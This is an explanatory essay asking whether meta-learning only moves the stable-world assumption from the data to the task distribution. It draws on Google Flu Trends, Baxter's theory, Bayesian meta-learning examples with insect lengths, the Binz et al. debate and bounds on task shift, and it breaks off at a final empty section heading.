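# Does meta-learning only move the stable-world assumption to the task distribution?

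## The stable-world principle and learners that are trained to adapt

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many separate problems so that it learns the next one faster or better. An ordinary forecasting program is fitted to one body of past data, and its forecasts depend on the future resembling that data. A meta-learned system allows for each new problem being different from the last, and uses a few examples to identify what kind of problem it is. Because this ability to adapt itself comes from training on past problems, whether it answers the old complaint that algorithms do well only in a stable world depends on that training.

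### The principle and the flu

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), excerpted in Behavioral Scientist as *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data. Under uncertainty, where the future can differ from the past in ways nobody could have listed beforehand, they lose their advantage, and a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, may predict better. Gigerenzer writes that the principle "applies to all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future".

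His main illustration is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Google's engineers selected 45 of 50 million search queries and used them to estimate each week the share of doctor visits due to flu. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and over the following year its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the spring of 2009, swine flu broke out of season. The model missed it because flu had been high in winter and low in summer in all its training years. Google responded with a bigger model of about 160 variables, which overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

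*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, 2022) compares this record with that of the "recency heuristic", which predicts that flu's share of visits will be the same this week as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits in an average week, so always predicting zero would have given an average error of about 1.8 points. The CDC later revises its counts, so in practice the heuristic would have had only the first release to work from. On first-release figures, the errors rise to 0.27 for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

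The heuristic did have an advantage, because it starts from last week's official count, whereas the original Google model had only search queries. But simplicity alone can't explain the result. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried an equally simple rule that repeats the value from the same point in the previous year. That rule also missed swine flu, and its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's. The recency heuristic won because it adapts each week to whatever pattern has replaced the old one, but the flu case doesn't show that only simple rules can adapt.

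### Stationary data, small worlds and priors

Gigerenzer uses "stable" in two senses. In the first, the data are stationary, meaning that the process behind them keeps the same probabilities over time, as a die does from throw to throw. In the second, the problem is well defined, so the person facing it knows the options and what could happen. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, describe the second sense as a contrast between risk, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and uncertainty, where some of these are unknown.

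The contrast goes back to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the axioms of Bayesian decision theory. Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones, which his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020): "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In a small world, a decision-maker can always look before leaping, because they can list every state of the world, every action and every consequence. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation arises. Savage thought his theory could not be fully applied even to planning a picnic, and according to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he called its use outside small worlds "preposterous". He thought chess was also beyond a full application of the theory, whereas Gigerenzer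 counts it as a stable problem, so the two distinctions do not match exactly.

In a large world, a learner mainly lacks a prior, the weight it gives to each possibility before seeing any data. Bayesian inference starts from a prior and reweights each possibility by how well it accounts for the observations. If nobody can say what the possibilities are, or how likely each one is, there is no agreed prior to start from.

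A prior is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Almost anyone asked to continue 1, 2, 3, 4 will say 5, but the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, and its next value is 29. Both answers fit the four numbers equally well, so the preference for 5 comes from the person's earlier experience with sequences.

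### Two loops of learning

Engineers usually supply inductive bias by hand, when they choose a model and the features of the data it will see. Meta-learning gets it from experience with other problems, called tasks. Each task has its own rule or probability distribution that generates its data. The tasks themselves are drawn from a probability distribution called the task distribution (also the task environment, or meta-distribution).

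Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, explain the process with the example of a biologist who has just discovered an insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. The inner loop learns about this one species from the specimens found so far. The outer loop runs over many species and changes the inner loop so that it learns better. Methods differ in which part of the inner loop they change. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, list several: the model's starting weights, a penalty that keeps it from overfitting, the features it uses, and the optimizer's steps.

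The most ambitious version learns the whole inner algorithm. In Binz and colleagues' set-up, the outer loop trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. After training, the weights stay fixed. As the network reads the lengths of specimens from a new species, its activations (the numbers its units compute as they process the input) change with each one, and its predictions improve. The slow learning of the outer loop therefore happens in the weights, while the fast learning of the inner loop happens in the activations. This fast learning is called in-context learning, which means adapting to a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. The term is most familiar from large language models, which can pick up a task from a few worked examples in a prompt.

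### Baxter's environment of tasks

The standard theory of when this should work is from Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Baxter models a task, such as telling Mary's face from other faces, as a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A single distribution Q over tasks determines how likely the learner is to meet each one. In a face-recognition environment, Q gives nearly all its weight to face-recognition problems. Baxter's earlier chapter, *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (1998), describes an environment where the support of Q, meaning the set of tasks to which it gives any weight, contains only face-recognition problems.

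The learner receives m examples from each of n tasks drawn independently from Q. It uses them to choose a hypothesis space, the set of candidate solutions it will search when the next task arrives. A good space is large enough to contain a decent solution to most tasks in the environment, but small enough that a few examples are enough to identify it. Baxter scores a space by the error of the best solution it contains, averaged over tasks drawn from Q.

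His main theorem bounds the gap between this score and the one the learner can measure on its training tasks. If n and m are both large enough, then with high probability the true score of every available space is at most a chosen margin ε worse than its measured score. For a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a figure of more than 50,000 tasks even for the simplest family of spaces, and a larger figure for a rich family. These figures are sufficient even in the worst case, and far fewer tasks can suffice in practice. In one experiment that Baxter recounts, a measure of similarity between images was trained on 400 Japanese characters and then used to learn 2,600 characters it had not been trained on.

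A learner can only find out what else the environment contains by seeing more tasks, because more examples per task only improve its knowledge of the tasks it already has. Zakerinia and colleagues find the same split between tasks and examples in their more recent bounds, where one term shrinks as the number of tasks grows and does not depend on the number of examples in each.

The result bounds the average error over Q, so a space with a low average error may still contain nothing useful for a few tasks. The bound does limit how common such tasks can be. If the average error is 0.05, at most a quarter of the tasks, weighted by Q, can have a best error of 0.2 or more. A "novel" task in this theory is one the learner has not seen before, drawn from the same Q as all the others. Baxter's examples of environments include spoken words, fingerprints and medical diagnosis. Baxter also lists stock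 price prediction but does not discuss it further.

### Why such training approximates Bayesian prediction

Baxter's theorem covers the choice of a hypothesis space. A sharper result applies to a network that learns its whole inner algorithm. Training the network on prediction error over many tasks pushes it towards Bayesian prediction, with the task distribution as its prior. Ortega and colleagues worked out this result in general, and Binz and colleagues restate it in simple form.

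In one version of the insect example, mean lengths across species follow a normal distribution with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Each training episode picks a random species and draws specimens from it. Before seeing each specimen, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible lengths. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual length, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many species. The network never receives the true mean of a species, and nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

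Now imagine collecting all the episodes that open with lengths of roughly 16, 12 and 15 cm. Species with a mean near 14 cm produce such an opening fairly often, and species with a mean of 8 cm hardly ever do. The collection has therefore sorted itself. The share of each species mean within it is exactly the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to that mean after those three observations. The fourth lengths in the collection follow what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

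p(next length | lengths so far) = Σ p(next length | mean) × p(mean | lengths so far)

where the sum runs over all possible species means. The network cannot tell these episodes apart, so it has to give one forecast for all of them, and under logarithmic loss the best single forecast is the one that matches the actual frequencies.

The proof that Binz and colleagues give, after a 1975 result by the statistician John Aitchison, makes this exact. Let r be any rival forecaster and p the posterior predictive distribution. The average extra loss of r is

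E[log p − log r] = Σ p(history) × KL(p ‖ r) ≥ 0

Here the sum runs over possible histories of observations, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. So no forecaster can beat the Bayesian one on average over the species the generator produces.

For the insects the Bayesian answer takes one line of arithmetic. Each piece of evidence counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/9 and each specimen 1/4, so three specimens together have 3/4. Their average length is 14.33 cm, and the estimate of the species mean is

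(10 × 1/9 + 14.33 × 3/4) ÷ (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm

The specimens carry 87% of the weight and the prior 13%. The estimate starts at 10 cm, rises to 14.2 cm after the first specimen, falls to 13.3 cm after the second and ends at 13.8 cm after the third. Its standard deviation shrinks from 3 cm to about 1.1 cm. The forecast for a fourth specimen is less certain, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm, because individuals differ however well the biologist knows their species.

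The half-centimetre difference between 14.33 and 13.8 comes from inductive bias. In a hand-built Bayesian model, a researcher would have to specify the 10 and the 3. The meta-learned network learns them from the species it trains on, and Binz and colleagues show that its predictions closely match the exact calculation on this example.

The network matches the Bayesian answer only if it is flexible enough to represent that answer, which is rarely a problem for a wide network, and if training finds it. Binz and colleagues know of no guarantee that training will, and the evidence that it does is experimental. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four "bandit" problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. They picked these problems because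 the exact optimum can be computed. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum, and separate training runs converged on much the same behaviour.

Trained networks also resemble the Bayesian solution in their internal states. To predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails, and then gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on this problem and found its internal states arranged in a grid much like a table of those two counts. Mikulik and colleagues tested the resemblance more formally by translating the states of trained networks into the states of the Bayesian solution and back, and the translation worked well on nearly all their tasks. These are all toy problems,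 but the results show that ordinary training can reach the optimum that the theory describes.

### The apparent escape

The stable-world principle does not seem to apply to a learner like this. It is a complex algorithm trained on a great deal of data, yet it needs only a few specimens of a new species, which does not have to resemble the last one. Ortega and colleagues make the same point with mazes. An agent trained in a single maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on many learns how to explore a new one. Similarly, a flu model trained on many epidemics with different seasons and different victims would infer the timing of the peak from the first weeks of data, and it would treat an outbreak in April the same way.

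Binz and colleagues go further and claim that meta-learning applies to Savage's large worlds. Their example of the usual difficulty is a Bayesian model of how people learn functions, whose designers had to decide in advance how common each type of function is. They chose 98.8% linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% other nonlinear functions. These figures worked well, but nobody could justify them. Meta-learning uses samples instead of such figures, so a large database of measured insects could replace a formula for how insects vary. Binz and colleagues call this ability to build Bayes-optimal learners for large worlds a unique feature of meta-learning. The samples still have to come from some distribution, though, and Ortega and colleagues themselves note that the usual setting "assumes a fixed distribution of tasks", which they call potentially "restrictive and unrealistic".

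## The argument that meta-learning only moves the assumption

A meta-learned system copes with change from one task to the next, but its training assumes that all the tasks come from one fixed distribution. The relocation argument is the objection that meta-learning therefore keeps the assumption of stability and only moves it, from the data to the task distribution. It has three premises:

1. Training guarantees good performance only on average, over the distribution that supplied the training tasks.
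2. Past tasks, however many there are, do not guarantee that future tasks will come from the same distribution.
3. A further level of learning, which learns how the task distribution changes, needs a stable distribution over those changes.

It follows from the three premises that some assumption of stability remains wherever the learning stops. The claim that meta-learning *merely* moves the assumption is stronger, because it means that the move gains nothing. This needs a fourth premise, that a stable task distribution is no more likely than stable data and no easier to check. The flu example gives a reason to doubt that premise, because it is easier to believe that the next epidemic will resemble one of many past epidemics than that it will come in winter.

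### What training guarantees

Premise 1 follows from the theorem behind meta-learning. The proof that no forecaster beats the Bayesian one averages over the distribution that generates the data, so the result doesn't apply to other distributions. Binz and colleagues explain that some such restriction is unavoidable because no learning algorithm does better than another when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can therefore be called optimal only under assumptions about the problem.

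The insect example shows how the restriction can lead to errors. Suppose the biologist travels to an island where species average 20 cm instead of 10 cm, with the same variation between and within species. In the training environment, only about one species in 2,300 has a mean that large. The table compares two estimates of a species' mean length by their average squared error in square centimetres, calculated from the example's numbers. The Bayesian estimate uses the prior from the training environment, as a well-trained network would, while the plain average uses only the specimens.

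| Environment | Specimens seen | Bayesian estimate | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (species average 10 cm) | 3 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Training (species average 10 cm) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Island (species average 20 cm) | 3 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| Island (species average 20 cm) | 10 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

In the training environment, the Bayesian estimate has a 13% smaller error than the plain average after three specimens. On the island, its error is more than double that of the plain average, because it is still pulled towards 10 cm. After ten specimens, most of the difference is gone. A real network might do worse than the exact calculation, since its training included very few insects that long.

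Agents that act also depend on their training conditions. Binz and colleagues describe work by Lange and Sprekeler, who varied the lifetime of the agents they trained. When lifetimes are short, the best policy is to take small rewards that are easy to find, but when they are long, exploring first is better. An agent trained for a short life would therefore have the wrong policy for a long one. Binz and colleagues also accept that a network trained only to predict insect lengths would not find its way through a maze.

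### Why past tasks do not guarantee future ones

Premise 2 is David Hume's problem of induction, applied to tasks. Hume argued that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on the principle that the future will resemble the past. We cannot prove this principle by logic, because nature could change its course without contradiction, or from experience, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, restates the problem for methods of prediction. A method is reliable if it will keep reaching mostly true conclusions, and its past successes cannot establish this without the same principle. A meta-learned network is such a method, and its past successes are its results on training and test tasks. No-free-lunch theorems express the same point mathematically.

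Hume also noticed, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts, that people can learn what causes what from a single careful experiment, which seems to conflict with his view that such beliefs come from repetition. He answered that they rely on a more general principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which "millions" of earlier experiments support. Similarly, the meta-learned network can change its estimate a lot after seeing a single specimen because it has trained on a great many other species. Hume thought the general principle was itself a product of habit, so on his view fast learning needs the past to resemble the future just as slow learning does.

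Probability theory has a more exact version of this resemblance, called exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes this as a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption. In Baxter's theory the tasks are exchangeable because they are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping the last training task with the first task after training would not change the sequence's probability.

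This shows precisely how the assumption moves. Binz and colleagues consider a species whose mean length might change with the seasons. If it does, specimens of that species are no longer exchangeable, and a network trained on unchanging species would make systematic mistakes. A network trained on species that also varied with the seasons could learn to allow for the change. The specimens would then not have to be exchangeable, though the species still would.

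### Samples in place of a written prior

Part of the exchange over Binz and colleagues' 2024 article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, which appeared with commentaries and a reply, bears directly on the relocation argument. Binz and colleagues define a large world as a problem where nobody can identify the prior, the likelihood (how probable the data are under each possibility), or both. For example, an insect's length depends on its species, climate, genes and age, and no biologist could write down a formula that combines them all. Measured samples remove the need for such a formula, and Binz and colleagues suggest collecting everyday decision problems in the same way. A network trained on those problems would provide a standard for judging human decisions.

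Two commentators, Calderan and Visalli, object that meta-learning doesn't remove the need to justify assumptions. Someone still has to choose the training tasks, the optimizer and the network's starting weights, and these choices work like a prior. Binz and colleagues had criticized a hand-made prior that assumes 98.8% of functions are linear. Calderan and Visalli ask why a choice of training functions should be any easier to justify.

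They also dispute that meta-learning is unique. A hierarchical Bayesian model puts a prior over possible priors and chooses among them using data from many problems, so it too learns how to learn. Other Bayesian methods use simulated samples when the likelihood cannot be computed.

Calderan and Visalli's remaining objection is the closest to premise 2. They write that in a large world, the assumptions a learner has acquired may no longer hold. Binz and colleagues admit that a researcher who changes the assumptions about the environment has to retrain the network from scratch. Calderan and Visalli infer that meta-learned models are justified only in small worlds, where earlier knowledge still applies. They add that Savage and Binmore saw no special justification for Bayesian solutions in large worlds, so imitating Bayesian inference is no reason to prefer a model there.

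In *Meta-learning*, their reply to the commentaries, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) concede that meta-learned models have priors, but claim as an advantage that nobody has to write the prior down. Researchers can instead measure it by asking people for samples of what they expect or by collecting problems that match the statistics of the real world. They also argue that a hierarchical Bayesian model can learn a prior only within a class of functions that its designer has fixed in advance. They do not respond to the argument about retraining.

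The two sides partly mean different things by a "large world". If it means a world where nobody can write down the prior, samples help, and Binz and colleagues are right that this extends what a modeller can do. But if it means a world where the old assumptions have failed, a network that relies on them will fail too, almost by definition. The admission about retraining does not settle the dispute, because it concerns a researcher who wants to test a different theory of human behaviour. A network trained on changing environments can adapt to similar changes with its weights fixed. It needs retraining when its training did not include that kind of change, and Calderan and Visalli's objection holds for those cases.

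### A prior measured with a language model

The claim that researchers can measure priors has since had a substantial test. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, including Binz, built models of human learning from tasks that a large language model had written. They call the method ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). Its premise is that a language model has learned the regularities of everyday life from text, so the problems it invents should resemble the problems people face.

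Jagadish and colleagues first asked Claude-v2, a model from Anthropic, for pairs of quantities where one predicts the other, such as calorie intake and weight. They then asked it for 20 pairs of values for each, such as 2,300 calories and a weight of 152. This produced about 10,000 problems in which the learner predicts a number. They made about 10,000 more that involve sorting items into categories, and three sets of about 7,000 that involve choosing the better of two options. For each kind of problem, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to predict each answer from the examples before it.

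The sample looked quite different from the hand-made prior. About 75% of the functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. To test whether this mattered, Jagadish and colleagues trained a second network on functions drawn from the hand-made prior and compared both networks with human behaviour. In one experiment, 177 people had drawn curves through scatter plots. The mean squared distance from the human curves was 0.017 for ERMI and 0.026 for the second network where the points filled the plot, and 0.022 and 0.042 where people had to continue the curve beyond the points.

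ERMI also did well on other kinds of problem, though by varying margins. In two experiments on choosing between options, it gave the best account of an estimated 73% of participants in one and 63% in the other. In one experiment on learning categories, it was barely ahead of an older Bayesian model, with 43% against 41%. The full comparison covers 15 experiments. Jagadish and colleagues also tested language models directly as models of behaviour, and ERMI predicted people's behaviour better.

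These results support Binz and colleagues on specification. A prior that nobody wrote down did better than one that experts had guessed, which at least partly answers Calderan and Visalli's question about how to justify the training data. But Jagadish and colleagues scored the models on how closely they resembled people. A network and a person who had both adapted to the same past would agree, and they could both be wrong if the tasks changed.

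The checks on realism have a similar limit. Jagadish and colleagues compared the number problems with 60 regression problems from real data, and the category problems with 28 real classification problems. For choices between options, they compared the three generated sets with one another. All the real data came from existing collections, and Claude-v2 learned from text that people had already written. Such samples are evidence about what tasks have been like so far, but they cannot establish premise 2's missing guarantee that future tasks will come from the same distribution.

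Moving the assumption can still make failure less likely. A modeller in 2008 who sampled a century of flu epidemics would have included 1918, when the first wave came in spring, so the resulting model would have been partly prepared for the timing of swine flu. This counts against the strong conclusion, because that change in timing made Google's model fail. The sample would not have given the same protection against a change that did not occur in that century.

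### The regress of levels

Premise 3 deals with the natural response to a changing task distribution, which is to learn how it changes. Suppose insects get smaller as the climate warms, so their average size across species drifts from year to year. An engineer could train a network on many regions with different warming histories, and the network could infer the drift in a new region from the species found there recently. It would rely on the new region's drift resembling the drifts in its training data. A third level could learn how the patterns of drift vary, but it would rely on the distribution of those patterns being stable.

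The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a similar series of levels in *Choice and Chance* (1966), an introduction to inductive logic. First-level arguments are about ordinary things, such as the length of the next insect. The second-level argument is that first-level arguments have mostly succeeded, so they will probably succeed next time. The third level supports the second in the same way, and so on. No rule has to justify itself, so the reasoning avoids the simple circle that Hume described. The support also isn't automatic, because a run of first-level failures would provide a second-level argument against relying on the first level.

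But an absurd system can pass the same test. Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that counterinduction's record of failure is, by its own standard, a reason to expect success. A counterinductivist can repeat this argument on every level, so a complete series of levels is no evidence that the predictions at the bottom are any good. In a later article on grades of inductive scepticism, Skyrms cites an ancient version of this worry from the sceptic Agrippa, who argued that a proof needs a criterion to show that it is a proof, and that the criterion in turn needs a proof.

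However, Skyrms's levels are levels of justification, and a network can work without a justification. It will predict well if the task distribution stays the same. Some philosophers hold that a reliable rule gives justified beliefs, whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. The regress affects the people who have to decide beforehand whether to rely on the network.

Any real system also has to stop at some level. In *Meta-learning goes hand-in-hand with metacognition*, another commentary on Binz and colleagues, Fields and Glazebrook (2024) consider a system in which one component does the meta-learning, and ask what trains that component. It cannot be more meta-learning, "on pain of infinite regress", so it has to be something less flexible. They conclude that every layered system has some departure from the optimum built in. In Binz and colleagues' own set-up, people choose the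 training tasks, the loss and the optimizer. An engineer could add a level that learns one of these, but would then have to choose how to train that level. This establishes the weak conclusion for any system that someone could build.

Gerhard Schurz has tried to stop the regress with a top-level method that needs no assumption of stability. It weights the available prediction methods by their past success, and in the long run it does as well as the best of them whatever the data. Schurz argues that this also justifies ordinary induction, because ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far. Henderson replies that justifying the top-level method does not justify ordinary induction. If ordinary induction stopped working, the top-level method would shift its weight to other methods, so its guarantee does not cover the method it currently favours. Nor would the guarantee cover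 a meta-learned network that such a method had selected.

Whether the regress supports the strong conclusion depends on whether the assumptions get better or worse at higher levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, held in different forms by Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton, that no single principle of uniformity lies behind all induction. Each inference has its own factual assumption, which other evidence has to support. Sober thinks the sceptical argument still succeeds, while Norton thinks the chain of support ends harmlessly. On Norton's view, a higher-level assumption can be better than the one it replaces. For example, physiology and climate science might give good reasons to expect a certain drift in insect size, even though nobody could justify the assumption that sizes stay constant.

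But independent examples usually become scarcer at each higher level. A biologist may have thousands of specimens from hundreds of species, but those species may come from only a dozen regions with a known climate history. In Baxter's theory, more examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks. Likewise, one level up, more species cannot make up for too few regions. A higher-level assumption may therefore be more plausible than the one it replaces and still have less data to support it.

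### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection to the relocation argument is that it applies to every learner, including the simple heuristics that Gigerenzer recommends. The recency heuristic for flu works because the level of flu in one week is usually close to the level the week before. Jagadish and colleagues also recount a study of the recognition heuristic, in which Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people which companies they recognized and found that the recognized company in a pair tended to have the higher stock returns. Gigerenzer's explanation was that the names people often come across, in headlines for instance, carry useful information. If newspapers began to write mostly about failing companies, people using the same heuristic would choose stocks with poor returns.

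The objection succeeds against the strong conclusion. If relying on a stable environment at some level meant that a method had gained nothing, a well-chosen heuristic would have gained nothing either, and Gigerenzer's case for heuristics would fail along with the case for meta-learning. The relocation argument alone therefore cannot show that heuristics are better than meta-learned systems. The objection is compatible with the weak conclusion and extends it to heuristics, because they also need an assumption of stability.

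Some methods also need weaker assumptions than others. On the island of long insects, the plain average still had an error of 1.33 after three specimens, because it never used information about other species. It assumes only that specimens of one species resemble each other. The Bayesian estimate also assumes that the new species resembles the old ones, and this extra assumption made it more accurate in the environment where it had trained. Gigerenzer can therefore still argue that a heuristic is safer where the task distribution is likely to change, but the argument has to rest on how much each method assumes.

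Meta-learning can also produce heuristics. Jagadish and colleagues trained separate networks on their three sets of choice problems. In one set, the options' attributes were ranked by importance, and the network trained on it leaned towards a single attribute. In another, the attributes all pointed in the same direction, and the network trained on that set gave them nearly equal weight. People use the same two shortcuts when they know the ranking or the direction. The shortcut each network used therefore depended on the distribution of tasks it was trained on.

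A person who picks a heuristic by hand faces the same dependence. Repeating last week's flu figure worked far better than repeating last year's, though the two rules are equally simple. To choose the better rule in advance, a forecaster would have needed to know that flu figures are usually closer to the previous week's than to the previous year's, and the evidence for that comes from past flu seasons.

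## What has to stay the same across tasks

According to Premise 1 of the relocation argument, meta-learning's guarantee applies to the distribution that supplied the training tasks. The premise doesn't specify how far later tasks can depart from that distribution before the learner fails. A "stable" task distribution could mean at least three things.

The strictest requirement is that the distribution of tasks stays the same, so that every kind of task turns up as often in use as in training. The proof that no forecaster beats the Bayesian one on average needs this. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the requirement with linear regression, where the learner predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Each task has its own coefficients. If the coefficients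 of new tasks come from a different distribution than those in training, the tasks have shifted, even though each one is still linear and has the same kind of inputs and noise.

A looser requirement is that the support of the task distribution stays the same. Tasks may become much more or less common, as long as every task that can appear had some probability in training.

The loosest assumption is that the tasks share some structure, such as a common set of features. Suppose an insect's weight always depends on its length and width, but in different proportions for different species. A learner that has found these two features only has to estimate two coefficients for a new species, even if they lie far outside the range it trained on. But if weight in a new region depends mainly on a feature it has learned to ignore, more examples will not help.

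### Insects of 40 centimetres

The insect example shows what each kind of change does to an ideal Bayesian learner, which computes the exact answer for its prior. In training, species' mean lengths were distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individual lengths varied around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Suppose the learner moves to a region where species means centre on 40 cm, ten standard deviations above the training average. Only about one training species in 10²³ would have a mean that large. The distribution has changed drastically but its support has not, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of lengths.

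If the specimens of a new species average 40 cm, the learner's estimate is a weighted average of 10 and 40, and after n specimens it falls short by

error = 30 ÷ (1 + 2.25n) cm

The 30 is the distance between the old average and the new one. The 2.25 is the weight of one specimen relative to the prior (1/4 divided by 1/9). The error is 9.2 cm after one specimen, 3.9 cm after three, 1.3 cm after ten and 0.4 cm after thirty. So the wrong prior delays the learner, but the error still shrinks toward zero. Whether the delay matters depends on how soon someone has to use the estimate.

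The normal prior gives every mean some probability, so enough data can correct it. A designer might just as reasonably have chosen a prior that allows only means between 5 and 15 cm, since about 90% of the training species fall in that range. That prior gives a mean of 40 cm zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise it, because the rule only multiplies the probability a possibility already has. As the long specimens come in, the probability concentrates just below 15 cm, and the estimate never passes 15. After a thousand specimens, the learner would be almost certain of a mean near 15 cm and would still give the next 40 cm specimen practically no chance.

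A change can affect individuals as well as species. Suppose that in the new region individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 10 cm, while the learner, with its original normal prior, still assumes 2 cm. The learner still finds the mean, because averaging works however much individuals vary, but it underestimates its uncertainty. After 30 specimens it reports a standard deviation of 0.36 cm for its estimate of the mean, when the typical error is about 1.9 cm. Its forecasts for single insects are worse. A range that should contain 95% of new specimens contains about 30% of them, and more data will not correct this, because the learner cannot represent the possibility that individuals vary more than they used to.

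This last case lies outside the support, because training gave no weight to any task in which individuals vary by 10 cm. The learner still gets the mean right because specimens in the new tasks, like those in the old ones, scatter around a fixed average. In a related test, Liu and colleagues trained real networks on linear problems with exact answers, then added noise to the answers. Outside one difficult region, the predictions followed the same trend as least squares, the standard statistical method. The networks gave only point predictions, though, so the test could not show whether they would have misjudged the uncertainty.

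These cases suggest that "stable" should apply only to what the learner treats as certain, which has to stay true, or nearly true, for every prediction that depends on it. The learner can adjust, after some delay, to changes in what it treats as merely probable. The normal prior fixes the spread of individuals but not the mean. The limited prior also rules out any species that averages more than 15 cm.

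### The price of an unlikely task

For an ideal Bayesian learner, a short derivation gives the cost of meeting an unlikely task. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of data is an average over tasks, in which each task counts according to its prior weight. All the terms in this average are positive or zero, so the total is at least as large as any one of them. If w is the prior weight of the task that is actually generating the data, then

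p(data) ≥ w × p(data | true task)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides turns these probabilities into losses:

learner's loss ≤ loss of a forecaster who knows the task + log(1/w)

With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, and a forecaster loses one extra bit whenever it gives what happened half the probability it should have. For a task with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the total extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Over 1,000 observations, that averages at most 0.02 bits per observation. The loss may be concentrated at the start, but at most 20 predictions can each have an expected extra loss of one bit or more, where the expectation is over the data that the task generates.

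The inequality holds for every sequence of data, without averaging over tasks, and similar arguments give guarantees that assume no task distribution. If the weight w is zero, the inequality guarantees nothing, because 1/w is infinite.

Species means form a continuous range, and a normal prior gives no weight to any single exact value, so the insects need an averaged version of the inequality. Compare the learner with a rival trained in the new region. Averaged over species from that region, the learner's total extra loss is at most

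KL(new task distribution ‖ old task distribution)

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, times 1.44 to convert it to bits. The island where species averaged 20 cm therefore costs at most 8 bits, and the region where they average 40 cm costs at most 72. In the second case the first specimen alone accounts for about 50 bits and the first three for 63, so most of the loss comes at the beginning.

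The learner that allows only means between 5 and 15 cm does far worse. On a species with a mean of 40 cm, it loses at least 113 bits more per specimen than a forecaster who knows the mean. The learner that is wrong about the spread of individuals loses about 15 bits per specimen once it has found the mean. Both losses continue with every new specimen.

The derivation also shows that a designer can prepare the learner for a foreseen change with little added loss. Suppose that one training species in 100 had individuals with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Discovering that a new species is of this kind would then add at most 6.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100) to the learner's total loss on that species, less than half of what the original learner eventually loses on each specimen. The total loss on each ordinary species would rise by at most 0.015 bits, because the combined weight of ordinary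 species falls only from 1 to 0.99.

Premise 1 is therefore right that performing best on average requires the same distribution. But performing well eventually requires only the same support, and a broad prior can have a very large support. However, the extra loss is small only relative to a long sequence, so a guarantee about the total loss is of little use to someone who has to act on the first specimen. The calculation also assumes an ideal learner. A real network will never have trained on anything like a species of weight 10⁻²³, and what it does there depends on how it extrapolates.

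### Bounds that add a penalty for task shift

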